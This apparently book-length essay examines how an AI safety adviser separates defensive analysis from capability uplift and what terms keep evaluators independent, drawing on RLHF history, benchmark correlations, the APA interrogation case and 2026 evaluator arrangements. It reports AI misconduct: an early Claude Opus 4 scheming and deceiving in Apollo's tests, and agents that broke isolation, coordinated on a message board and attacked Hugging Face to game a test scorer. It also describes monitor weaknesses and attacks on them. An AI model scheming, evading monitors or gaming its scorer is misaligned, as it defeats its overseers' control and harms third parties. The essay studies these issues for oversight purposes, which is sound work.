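Measurement can lead a developer to release a riskier system or a safer one. In the earlier model with k at 10, suppose outsiders have done 20 units of safety work but the developer believes they have done 40. The developer will choose a C of 30 and expect a 47 percent chance of survival, when the real chance is 22 percent. If an adviser corrects the mistake, the developer will cut C to 10 and the chance of survival will rise to 61 percent. Trammell therefore suggests that, if developers underestimate the danger, evaluating their models is an alternative to making them safer.

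If the developer makes the opposite mistake, believing outsiders have done only 20 units of work when they have done 40, it chooses a C of 10, and survival is 78 percent. If an adviser then tells it the truth, it raises C to 30, and survival falls to 47 percent. Trammell therefore recommends work whose effectiveness developers underestimate. He mentions doing safety work secretly as an extreme case, though he doubts this is usually possible.

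An adviser can't follow that recommendation by understating her results, because that would deceive her client. Pell can report that the repaired monitor misses only one attack in ten and add, just as prominently, that a launch three times as large would cancel the improvement.

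## Telling defensive analysis from capability uplift

Safety advice can also directly make a model more dangerous, whatever its developer decides about the release. Pell's help with long tasks would make Dunmore's model more dangerous even if Dunmore sold it to the same million customers on the planned date. Pell needs to recognise this kind of help before she gives it.

### Labels and good intentions

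Dunmore's manager filed the request about long tasks under safety, and Pell wants to protect hospitals. Neither fact settles what her advice will do.

People often call research "safety" because of who did it. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) calls this "safety by association" and suggests that some of the work would pass for ordinary capabilities research if different people had written it. Companies also like the label because it makes them look responsible, and researchers like it because it helps them win safety grants. The paper uses "safetywashing" to mean presenting gains in capability as gains in safety.

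Even careful people find it hard to tell defensive analysis from capability uplift. According to *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research*, 80,000 Hours took a software engineering job off its list of handpicked vacancies because the work looked closer to capabilities than it had in the original advertisement. The organisation has called the distinction "extremely fuzzy" and admitted to a poor record of predicting which research will help safety. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) makes a different criticism, that AI developers use "safety" to mean alignment or capability tests, while safety engineers use it to mean the specific hazards of a system in the setting where it will be used.

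Even accurately labeled alignment research can serve bad ends, because it aims to make models behave as their developers intend, and some developers have bad intentions. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns that people could deliberately misuse alignment methods. It still opposes stopping the research, because models without safeguards help criminals and misaligned autonomous systems could do serious harm.

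### The history of learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known case of safety research that became part of a product. It usually has three steps.

1. People compare pairs of answers from a model and choose the better one.
2. The developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict their choices.
3. The developer trains the first model to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

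Paul Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, defended his work on RLHF at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020. He thought the simplest plausible way to align a powerful system was to have people judge its actions and train it to act in ways they approved of. He expected the basic version to fail in hard cases, such as when people could not tell whether an action was good. But he thought researchers needed a working version before they could study those failures or build something better, such as a system in which AI models debate before a human judge.

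The method also made models much more pleasant to use. OpenAI reported in 2022 that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. That November it released ChatGPT, which had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January.

Christiano argued that his work had sped up AI only slightly. He thought that training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well as training it with human feedback, and that companies would have adopted human feedback anyway once they needed it. He guessed that he was among the 100 people who had done most to accelerate AI in those years, though not the top ten, and that he had brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

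A commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* argued that ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft and added about $10 billion to investment in AI, and that human feedback was mostly responsible. Christiano replied that a free and convenient chat window mattered more, and that the public would soon have discovered how good the models were anyway. He could accept the $10 billion figure once the commenter explained that it was a share of perhaps $200 billion to $500 billion in total. Christiano estimated that releasing ChatGPT had brought artificial general intelligence one to four weeks closer, while the commenter estimated eight to sixteen weeks.

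The evidence that might have settled the argument was poor. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, behaved so badly that the critic considered it commercially unviable. The critic inferred that a product needed human feedback, but that inference relied on someone else's guess that Microsoft had not used human feedback. Another reader thought Microsoft had trained the chatbot badly.

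A second critic argued that if companies would have developed the method anyway, the safety researchers achieved nothing, and if not, they did harm by advancing capabilities. Christiano answered that doing something sooner matters, and that a harmful side effect has to be weighed against the benefits. His answer is right but incomplete, because an adviser has to make the same assumption about what would have happened without her when she counts the harm as when she counts the good. If companies would have had the method two years later, the researchers brought forward two years of safety lessons and two years of better products.

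Nobody in this exchange doubted the researchers' good intentions. Christiano himself rejected any vague link between progress on RLHF and progress on alignment, and wanted researchers to name the failure each project would help fix.

### Five tests

Pell learns less from the label on a piece of advice than from how much the advice adds, whether it improves general ability, whether it supplies a method, who receives it, and whether she can take it back.

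How much advice adds depends on what Dunmore would soon have had without it. Suppose Pell tells the engineers about a published technique for making models keep notes. If they read the same journals, she has saved them about a week. If she designs a new technique that saves them three months, she has added much more. This uplift test works well for those two cases but poorly for human feedback. Even after the product came out, informed people still disagreed about what would have happened without human feedback, and an adviser has to make the same guess in advance.

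The general-ability test separates advice that makes a model better at most things from advice that only makes it safer. Advice on removing a model's knowledge of how to make nerve agents passes easily, because it doesn't improve the model at anything else. But advice on finely controlling what a model will discuss also passes, and a censor would want that control. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that some alignment work may raise the risk of catastrophic misuse in this way, though whether it does is an empirical question. It proposes looking for safety methods that don't give anyone such fine control.

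Pell can also check whether she is naming a fault or supplying a method. Saying "The model loses track after several hours" names a fault that any customer would notice, while designing a memory for the model supplies a method. The monitor is a harder case because naming its fault also supplies a method. Once Pell explains that it judges each message separately, an engineer can see how to repair it and a thief can see how to get past it.

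That makes the recipient important. The engineers who maintain the monitor need her explanation, but an audience at a public conference should not hear it until the engineers have finished the repair. Judging by recipient works less well inside a company, where the person who repairs the monitor may sit beside the person who trains the next model, or may later take that job. Remmelt Ellen's warning about giving colleagues ideas for dangerous abilities applies here.

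Finally, Pell can ask whether she could withdraw the help if it turned out to be a mistake. If she runs the practice networks on her own computers and lets Dunmore's model connect to them, she can disconnect it later, but she can't take back copies she has handed over. This test counts against every warning, because nobody can unlearn one, but that is a bad reason to keep quiet about a broken monitor. The test is most useful when the others leave her unsure.

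### Measuring general ability

Researchers can measure part of the general-ability test. Ren and colleagues used four steps to find which safety benchmarks (standard tests) mostly track how capable a model is.

1. They collected the scores of dozens of models on 12 ability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense.
2. They rescaled each benchmark so that its scores had an average of 0 and a variance of 1.
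3. They found the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differed most, known as the first principal component. A model's total on this combination was its capability score. It captured about 71 percent of the variation among the 26 chat models.
4. They ranked the same models by capability score and by each safety benchmark, with higher scores meaning safer, and calculated how closely the rankings agreed.

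The measure in the last step is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. With n models and no ties, it equals 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety, the squared differences add up to 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8.

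| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | It gives answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats groups alike in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
| Automated jailbreaks (GCG) | It resists text generated to defeat its refusals | −0.28 |
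| Sycophancy | It does not just repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, the correlation between American students' maths scores on two college entrance exams, the SAT and the ACT, is about 0.82. Ren and colleagues counted anything below 0.4 as low. Around half of the safety benchmarks they studied were closely tied to capability or computing power, so a company could raise those scores just by training a larger model. Negative correlations are a different warning, because more capable models tended to do worse on those benchmarks.

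Calibration is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Its correlation with accuracy across language models depended heavily on how it was measured. The correlation was 0.96 with the Brier score, a common measure, because the formula also rewards being right, but only 0.20 with a measure that leaves accuracy out.

These figures describe benchmarks across many models, but Pell needs to know how her advice changes a single model. Ren and colleagues accept that even the Brier score can be useful for comparing techniques on one model. They doubt that researchers will keep to this use once a benchmark becomes popular, but Pell can in her own work. Suppose the model finishes 40 of 100 office tasks and breaks into 12 of 50 practice networks. After the monitor repair, both figures are unchanged and the monitor misses one attack in ten, down from three in ten. After she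 helps it with long tasks, the model finishes 60 office tasks and breaks into 20 networks. Dunmore's manager could hardly describe the second result as only a gain in safety.

### Newer evidence

Later work supports the idea that safety can be separated from ability but gives less reason to trust any single correlation.

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tries to separate honesty from accuracy. It asks models factual questions neutrally, then gives them a reason to answer falsely, such as a request for a misleading press statement. A model counts as lying if it contradicts its own neutral answer. Across 27 models, training compute correlated at 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. A developer that reported only accuracy and called it "truthfulness" would be presenting a gain in knowledge as a gain in honesty.

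Two systems with similar abilities can also behave very differently. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight smartphone-operating AI agents at 700 risky moments, such as a screen asking for payment. Claude Opus 4.6 and MobileAgent 3.5 both completed about 53 percent of ordinary tasks, but at the risky moments Claude took the safe action 58 percent of the time and MobileAgent 16 percent.

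Tang and colleagues also found that an agent can look safe because it is incompetent. AutoGLM 9B took an unsafe action at fewer than 10 percent of the risky moments, but at 71.5 percent of them it did nothing useful. An engineer who helped it find the right button might turn some of those harmless failures into unauthorised payments. Dunmore's model may likewise be failing to harm hospitals because it loses track of its task halfway through an attack. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reviews 40 benchmarks and notes preliminary findings from several that more capable agents are easier to attack or misbehave more on their own.

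The strongest challenge to the 2024 method is *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), which ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models. One of them, R-Judge, tests whether a model can tell safe records of an agent's actions from unsafe ones. Its correlation with MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was 0.71 when R-Judge was scored by average accuracy on both kinds of record, and 0.16 when it was scored only by how many safe records the model recognised. With only nine models, the second correlation had been 0.85. An apparent trade-off between two of the safety benchmarks, a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, disappeared across 18.

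The claim that a benchmark only measures capability may hold for only one scoring method and one set of models. This matters because people have begun to propose using measured correlations with capability to allocate funding. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes an alignment fund that would pay only for projects whose correlation stays below a limit. Applicants would then have a reason to choose whichever metric and models gave the lowest correlation.

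A low correlation with capability isn't proof of safety either, because a benchmark could be unrelated to capability and still miss whatever hurts people. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues reviewed 210 benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) and found that 81 percent test only for risks their designers had already specified. Only 36 of the benchmarks distinguish between more and less severe harm.

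### Elicitation, test tasks and reliability

Three common kinds of safety work fall in the middle on most of the tests.

Evaluators often have to draw out a model's full dangerous ability to measure it, which they call elicitation. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) explains that half-hearted testing is not enough because safety research has to show that nobody can make a system do something, while most AI research has to show that a system can do it. If Pell gives Dunmore's model poor tools and it fails, thieves with better tools may succeed. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls for more reliable ways to elicit dangerous abilities, because current tests cannot show that a model lacks a given one.

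Good elicitation produces a recipe for a more dangerous model. Pell can report how many networks the model broke into and keep her set-up private. She can also stop once she has matched the skill and budget of the attackers she is worried about. Going further would give Dunmore a better estimate of the worst case, but Pell might have to invent something that no thief would have found for years. Forecasting raises a similar problem. One respondent in *Expert Survey* (2025) feared that research on predicting new abilities would help to produce dual-use advances that cancelled its benefits.

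Test tasks are easier to protect. Dunmore's engineers could train the next model on Pell's practice networks, which would make the model better at hacking and spoil her measurements, since she could no longer tell skill from familiarity. Keeping some tasks private reduces both problems. MASK published 1,000 of its examples and held back 500 to check whether developers had trained on the public ones. Pell could show Dunmore a few sample networks so it can judge whether the test is fair, and run the others herself.

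Reliability fixes are the hardest of these to classify. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) observes that alignment problems may hold back capabilities, because nobody can make good use of a system they cannot control. Solving such a problem improves safety but may also speed up capability development.

Pell can separate the safety part of some of these fixes from the capability part. When Dunmore's model loses track of a long task, she could help make it stop and report that it is lost, without helping it carry on. She would measure success by how seldom it reports unfinished work as complete, and check that the number of tasks it finishes stays about the same. If that number rises sharply, she has also made the model more capable.

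### How export law treats advice

Export-control law has dealt with a similar problem for much longer. EU Regulation 2021/821 covers exports of goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. It counts advice, training and consultancy, even by telephone, as technical assistance, so an expert can fall under it without shipping anything.

Suppose an engineer in Lyon advises a laboratory outside the EU on keeping a fermenter sterile, and the fermenter is on the EU's control list. If the authorities have told her that the fermenter may be intended for biological weapons, she needs a licence to give that advice. If she knows this herself, she must notify them, and they decide whether she needs one. These requirements depend on what the recipient will do with the equipment, even though sterility is normally a matter of safety.

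The rules resemble several of the five tests. They exempt information already in the public domain, which adds little, and basic scientific research. They exempt advice to people in certain partner countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan. They also exempt the minimum assistance needed to install, run, maintain or repair something already approved for export.

This last exemption is a useful model for Pell, but the rest of the law would seldom help her. It would not apply if she and Dunmore were both in the EU, or if Dunmore were American. More fundamentally, the law works best when a recipient has one identifiable purpose. Dunmore's model has a million customers, nearly all harmless, so it has no single end use, and Pell has to consider what her advice makes possible for all of them.

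### Separating the content in practice

Pell can apply the tests most easily if she prepares before she starts work, while she still has nothing to hand over.

Before starting each task, Pell should write down what she will deliver, for what purpose, and what she will leave alone. For the model's false reports, she might write "reduce claims that unfinished work is finished; do not extend the length of tasks". *Misalignment or misuse?* recommends that technical papers on alignment include a short assessment of dual-use risks, and Pell could attach a similar one-page assessment with her answers to the five tests.

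She should then report her findings and fixes separately. Dunmore's release committee needs to know that the monitor misses three attacks in ten and why that is dangerous, but it does not need the code for a fix. Separate reports also make it easier to share the findings with a regulator later, if her contract allows.

Before Pell sends either report, a second reviewer should check it for anything that would help someone build a more capable model. Pell would struggle to do this herself because she knows what she intended each sentence to do. Ideally, the reviewer would have experience training models, since a specialist in hospital security might not notice that a remark about the model's memory would save a developer three months of work.

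In both reports she should include only the detail the reader needs to act on a finding and check it. Three examples of a split attack may be enough for the monitor's engineers, who do not need the 200 she used to measure it. But if she leaves out so much that nobody at Dunmore can reproduce a fault, a manager in a hurry may decide that it does not exist.

The same reasoning gives her tiers of circulation. For the monitor they might look like this.

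| Reader | What Pell provides |
|---|---|
| Public | The miss rate, and whether Dunmore has finished the repair |
| Release committee | The general cause, the danger to hospitals and the remaining risk |
| Monitor's engineers | A few worked examples and the recommended repair |
| Pell and her reviewer only | The full set of attacks and the elicitation set-up |

Dunmore could abuse a system like this to hide an embarrassing result by classing it as too dangerous to share. Pell can prevent some of that by keeping the main finding in every tier and reducing only the detail from one tier to the next. Other developers with similar monitors belong in the table alongside the release committee, because those developers need to know the general cause.

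### Sorting Pell's four requests

| Test | Hacking measurement | Monitor diagnosis | List of repairs | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it adds | A more accurate count | A cause that Dunmore's engineers had missed | A standard for the repair | Three months' head start |
| General ability | None, if she keeps her set-up | None | None, if it covers only safeguards | A large gain |
| Fault or method | Fault | Both at once | Method, for protection | Method, for nearly any use |
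| Recipient | Release committee | Monitor's engineers | Managers and engineers | Engineers who build the product |
| Can she take it back? | Yes, if she hosts the networks | No | No | No |

The measurement is defensive analysis as long as Pell keeps the practice networks and her elicitation method. The diagnosis is also defensive, but it could do real damage if misused, which is a reason to restrict who sees it. The list of repairs is defensive if every item concerns a safeguard. She should watch for a manager who adds "improve memory" to the list, arguing that forgetful agents are unsafe.

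Her help with long tasks is capability uplift. It clearly fails the general-ability test, and nothing in the other tests offsets that. She should refuse to give it in the form Dunmore requested and offer to work on the false reports.

That offer leads to a part of the work where Pell cannot separate defensive analysis from capability uplift. A model that reports it is lost does less damage than one that falsely reports it has finished. But each admission also shows Dunmore's engineers where the model went wrong, and they can use that to train a successor that does not get lost. Pell can keep her own advice within its scope, but she cannot control what the engineers learn from a more honest model. A separate report or a smaller circulation list won't solve this, because the same admission that reduces the damage also shows the engineers what to fix.

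The line between defensive analysis and capability uplift can also shift over time. Ren and colleagues found that scores on ANLI, a set of language problems written to fool the best models of its day, now closely track general ability, although the test may once have measured something distinct. A fix that only makes today's model safer could later become a standard part of building more capable ones, as human feedback did.

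Pell has to give advice like this in full or not at all. She can estimate how many thefts honest reporting would prevent, how much sooner the engineers would have a better model, and how many more thefts that model would make possible before the monitor catches up. She has good reason to go ahead if the repaired monitor already catches long attacks. Otherwise, she should ask Dunmore to finish it first.

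## Terms of engagement: independence, publication and the use of an adviser's name

Pell can keep her reports within scope and still lose control of how Dunmore uses her name. Suppose she finds that the monitor misses three attacks in ten, and Dunmore's sales staff then tell hospitals that "independent experts have tested our safeguards". The claim is true, but hospitals that have not read her report will probably take it as a recommendation.

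An adviser's presence can reassure people even when her advice should worry them. How much it does so depends partly on terms she can negotiate before she starts, such as who pays her and what she may publish.

### Psychologists at interrogations

In 2005 the American Psychological Association (APA) had to decide whether psychologists could help the US military interrogate detainees at Guantanamo Bay and elsewhere. Newspapers had already reported abuse. An APA task force met for three days in June and approved the work as long as psychologists kept interrogations "safe, legal, ethical and effective". The APA's board soon adopted this as policy.

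In November 2014 the APA hired lawyers to investigate. Hoffman, Carter and colleagues (2015), in *Independent Review Relating to APA Ethics Guidelines, National Security Interrogations, and Torture*, concluded that APA officials had colluded with the Defense Department. Sutton (2015), in *Torture report 'will help define the meaning of psychology'*, quotes them describing the result as "loose, high-level ethical guidelines".

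Officials who defended the policy said a psychologist's presence protected detainees. People with complete power over a prisoner tend to treat him more and more harshly unless somebody stops them, a tendency known as behavioural drift. A psychologist watching the interrogation could notice the drift and step in. The military already used such observers on courses that teach American troops to withstand capture, because even instructors playing captors can go too far.

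Hoffman and colleagues thought this was partly right. If interrogators were deliberately causing distress, a monitor would be important, and psychologists were among the best candidates. But the policy also asked the psychologist to help make the interrogation effective. The interrogator's partner would therefore be judging whether the questioning had gone too far, under intense pressure to get information and without a clear rule to follow. A training course doesn't create the same pressure, because nobody believes that lives depend on the pretend prisoner's answers. Some psychologists might have resisted the pressure of a real interrogation, but others might not have. If safety had been the only reason for having psychologists there, the APA could have limited them to monitoring, but it chose not to.

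Three task force members from outside the Defense Department had wanted stricter rules. One of them, Michael Wessells, asked for specific prohibitions on techniques such as sleep deprivation. Stephen Behnke, the APA's ethics director, promised a casebook of examples within four to six months, and the three approved the report. The day after the report became public, the APA claimed that it set "strict ethical boundaries". Six months later nobody had worked on the casebook, and Wessells resigned. APA leaders still cited the three members' approval as proof that the policy did not simply reflect the Defense Department's wishes. Hoffman and colleagues considered this unfair, but the three accepted that a firm refusal to sign might have made a difference.

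An expert's opinion could also have had a legal effect. Under a Justice Department memo, a harsh technique was not torture if a psychologist or another relevant expert said it would not cause severe suffering. Some critics allege the APA wrote its policy to supply such experts. Hoffman and colleagues found no evidence that APA officials had this purpose in mind, and could not determine whether anyone in the government did.

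In August 2015 the APA's governing council banned psychologists from national security interrogations and from detention sites that operate outside or in violation of international law. The argument continued, with the Society for Military Psychology posting a response from its own task force on its *Hoffman Report* page and TRANSCEND publishing a rebuttal of that response by critics of the old policy.

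The AI case differs in an important way, because an interrogator who keeps a detainee awake for days means to make him suffer, while Dunmore does not want anyone to rob hospitals. If the interrogator's act is wrong however carefully he does it, no monitor can make it right, but a complete repair could make Dunmore's release permissible. A ban on advising AI developers would therefore be harder to justify than the APA's ban. It would also be harder to enforce, because AI testers have no professional association that can discipline them.

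Two parts of the case do apply to Pell. If she helped the model with long tasks while judging how dangerous it was, she would have two conflicting jobs, as the psychologist did. And if she approved the release because Dunmore promised to finish the repair later, Dunmore could use her approval whether or not it kept the promise.

### Apollo Research and Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with a system card, a report on how the model had performed in tests. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, had examined an early version for Anthropic and advised against deploying it "either internally or externally" because it schemed and deceived so often. Apollo believed that the model was not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe by scheming.

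Anthropic printed this advice in the system card and said its own tests had shown similar behaviour. It thought the main cause was that the early version obeyed harmful instructions from whoever set it up, and in most of its tests Apollo had told the model to pursue some goal "at any cost". Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning data containing harmful instructions of this kind. It changed the training in several ways and reported that the final model very rarely followed such instructions.

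But Anthropic had no results from Apollo's tests on the final model. It relied on similar scenarios in its own audits to conclude that the model now behaved roughly like others already on the market. A commenter on *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* found it strange that Anthropic had not hired Apollo again, but thought much worse of companies that admitted no risks.

Anthropic changed the version that Apollo had objected to, so it did not ignore the advice. Its explanation is plausible, but the public has only Anthropic's word that the changes were enough. An obvious fault can hide subtler ones, which a second round of tests might have found.

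Apollo did not vouch for the final model. Readers know this only because the system card named the version Apollo had tested and quoted its recommendation. If Anthropic had written just that Apollo had evaluated Claude Opus 4, its work would have looked like approval.

METR has faced a similar problem. It began as a team at the Alignment Research Center, which tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. The centre warned that it could not reliably judge the released model without testing the final version and doing its own retraining. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* repeats that warning and describes METR's early work with developers as informal pilots.

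### METR and the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to test how well its AI agents could hack software. Some of the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let two METR employees and one from Redwood Research investigate, which led to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

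The investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had been given tasks that were unintentionally impossible and were looking for a way to fool the automatic scorer. METR concluded that they attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

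OpenAI first invited the investigators for two days and gave them about 285 selected transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. When METR pointed out that the data it had received were incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and supplied a much broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300. METR then traced a random sample of 100 messages to check for gaps and estimated that its transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board.

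METR also could not question the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated, or search OpenAI's systems itself. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), far too much for three people to read in six days, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the analysis, although the same model accounted for about 5 percent of the attackers. METR noticed no lies but said it could not rule them out.

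OpenAI could also remove any non-public information. METR's private report to the company contained more than 100 excerpts of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the others. In response to further comments from OpenAI, METR made corrections and changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone.

METR disclosed all this. It stated at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions. It also admitted that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future had affected some of its drafting and editing decisions, though it stood by its main claims. Readers can use the statement about removals to judge how much they are missing, but they cannot tell how alarming the report was before the changes in tone.

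The investigation also shows how a developer can borrow an adviser's authority without saying anything false. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* mentions that METR and Redwood assessed the model's behaviour and that their work informed OpenAI's own analysis. A reader could easily assume that METR had checked the rest of the report. METR had not seen it before publication, and wrote in its own report that confirming OpenAI's claims was outside its task.

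### Payment, equity and secrecy

As usual, METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models during the investigation. It is funded by individuals, charitable foundations and public bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. An evaluator with that much support can risk annoying a developer, but it still needs the developer's permission to see anything.

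Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic's direct payments to Accenture fit this rule poorly. Each company also expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Accenture runs the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Accenture is big enough to survive without Anthropic, but it could lose a lot of business. Anthropic concedes that pooled or government money would be better but says that neither is available yet.

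Developers have good reasons to demand some secrecy. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key to public AI models, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. An evaluator that works for competing developers could also leak one company's methods to another. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, METR's team at Anthropic therefore works apart from the rest of METR, and even colleagues on other Anthropic projects cannot see its work.

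Secrecy can leave the public with very little information. In March, METR (2026) reported on an exercise in attacking the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents. Anthropic received the full 26-page report, and some of METR's staff saw a redacted copy. The public learned that METR had found several new weaknesses, that Anthropic had fixed some of them, and that none severely undermined the main claims in an earlier risk report. METR could hardly have released everything, because publishing the attacks would have helped attackers, but readers had to take its summary on trust.

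A better arrangement is to let the evaluator see what the developer wants to hide and say whether hiding it is reasonable. METR did this when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave METR the complete text, and METR (2026) assessed the redactions on criteria that included their scope and whether it agreed with Anthropic's stated reasons for them.

### Embedded evaluators

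In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on AI companies to slow down and promised to place outside evaluators inside Anthropic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same. The evaluators would have access similar to an employee's to how each company trains, tests and deploys its models.

Anthropic acted first, and the six METR employees there had started by 15 October. They have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three levels of access that Anthropic is developing.

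| Level | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First, used by SecureBio | A narrow investigation | Anthropic must approve it |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions, which evaluators can challenge in public |
| Third, used by METR | Similar to an employee's | Much the same as the second |

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report. Anthropic says it may give SecureBio more access and wider publication rights afterwards. Accenture's work is also at an early stage, and Accenture has narrower rights than METR.

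METR has more freedom to publish under its terms with Anthropic than it had under its August terms with OpenAI. OpenAI could remove anything that was not public. Anthropic can remove only material in narrow categories agreed beforehand, and it cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. METR has promised to describe the scope and limits of its work, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. These terms resulted from a dispute. Reuters had reported a few days earlier that both developers wanted significant control over what evaluators published because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

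By mid-October, OpenAI had not published a plan for embedding evaluators. Later in the autumn it signed safety agreements with four firms. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so its agreement resembles hired research more than a public check.

### From invitation to required audit

A developer that invites an evaluator can stop inviting it. Illinois's SB 315 limits that freedom by requiring a yearly audit. Under such a law, Dunmore could not respond to an embarrassing report by skipping the next year's audit.

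The developer could still look for a friendlier auditor, because it does the hiring. Publicly traded American companies have had to hire auditors for decades, but those auditors have not always been independent. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding large debts. Congress then barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. Some critics of private AI auditors expect the same conflicts of interest and want government regulation instead.

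Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank does not choose its examiner. SB 315 falls between the two arrangements, since the developer must accept an auditor but chooses and pays the firm.

A legal requirement also makes the auditor's opinion more consequential. Hospitals might take a clean audit as official approval and stop worrying, although the law leaves the release decision with Dunmore. If Pell became Dunmore's auditor, she could worry less that her presence was a favour to the company, but she would have more reason to state exactly what she had not examined.

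### Who chooses the questions

Money can bias an adviser without making her dishonest. From the 1950s, American tobacco companies funded a lot of university research on cancer, much of it on causes other than smoking. Individual studies could be sound even though the programme as a whole drew attention away from cigarettes. Critics fear that AI developers will likewise fund research on the questions that threaten them least. Experts also worry that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers.

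METR's investigation gives a rare chance to compare the questions an evaluator wanted to ask with those it got to ask. In July 2026 METR had published a list of questions that an outside investigation of such an incident should answer. Six of the seven questions it agreed with OpenAI were close to ones on the list. OpenAI requested the seventh, whether the tests had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The seven questions did not cover three topics from METR's list: whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. The agreement also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and its planned repairs.

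The public therefore learned a lot more about what the agents did than about what OpenAI should have done differently. This doesn't prove that OpenAI was avoiding awkward questions, since the investigators had planned to stay only two days and some of the missing topics would have taken much longer. But METR took no fee, so refusing payment is not enough to give an evaluator control over the questions. Even an unpaid evaluator depends on the developer for access and wants to be invited back.

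Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) defends close involvement. Evaluators have usually tested a model shortly before its release, but a model can do damage inside the company long before then. The danger also depends on the company's monitors and procedures, which nobody can examine from outside. Apollo was trying to become an embedded evaluator, so it had an interest in this conclusion. The Hugging Face attack nevertheless supports the paper's argument. OpenAI never intended to release the main model involved, so no test of its public products would have revealed what that model did.

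Access is worth having even on imperfect terms, provided the developer does not choose the questions alone. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers make specific claims about safety and evaluators publicly confirm or refute them. This would make evasion harder, but a developer could omit the claim it was least able to defend. Evaluators should therefore be able to say which claims are missing. METR's practice of publishing its questions in advance is also useful because it lets anyone see afterwards which ones the developer left out.

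### Terms that change an adviser's responsibility

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that evaluators do not reduce the company's accountability and that the safety of its models remains its responsibility. It is proper for a developer to say this, but it does not excuse the evaluator. Pell and Dunmore can both be responsible for the same release, and Pell's responsibility does not shrink because Dunmore accepts its own.

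Her terms change her responsibility if they change what she contributes to Dunmore's decision or what she can do when Dunmore misuses her work. Refusing payment and shares doesn't directly change either. It removes a motive for bias and gives people more reason to believe her, but if she approves a bad repair, hospitals are in the same danger whether or not Dunmore paid her.

A right to publish matters more, because it lets her warn hospitals that the monitor misses three attacks in ten. If she may publish before the release but does not, she cannot blame a confidentiality clause. The date matters because, if she has to wait until six months after the release, she can explain what went wrong but not help hospitals avoid it.

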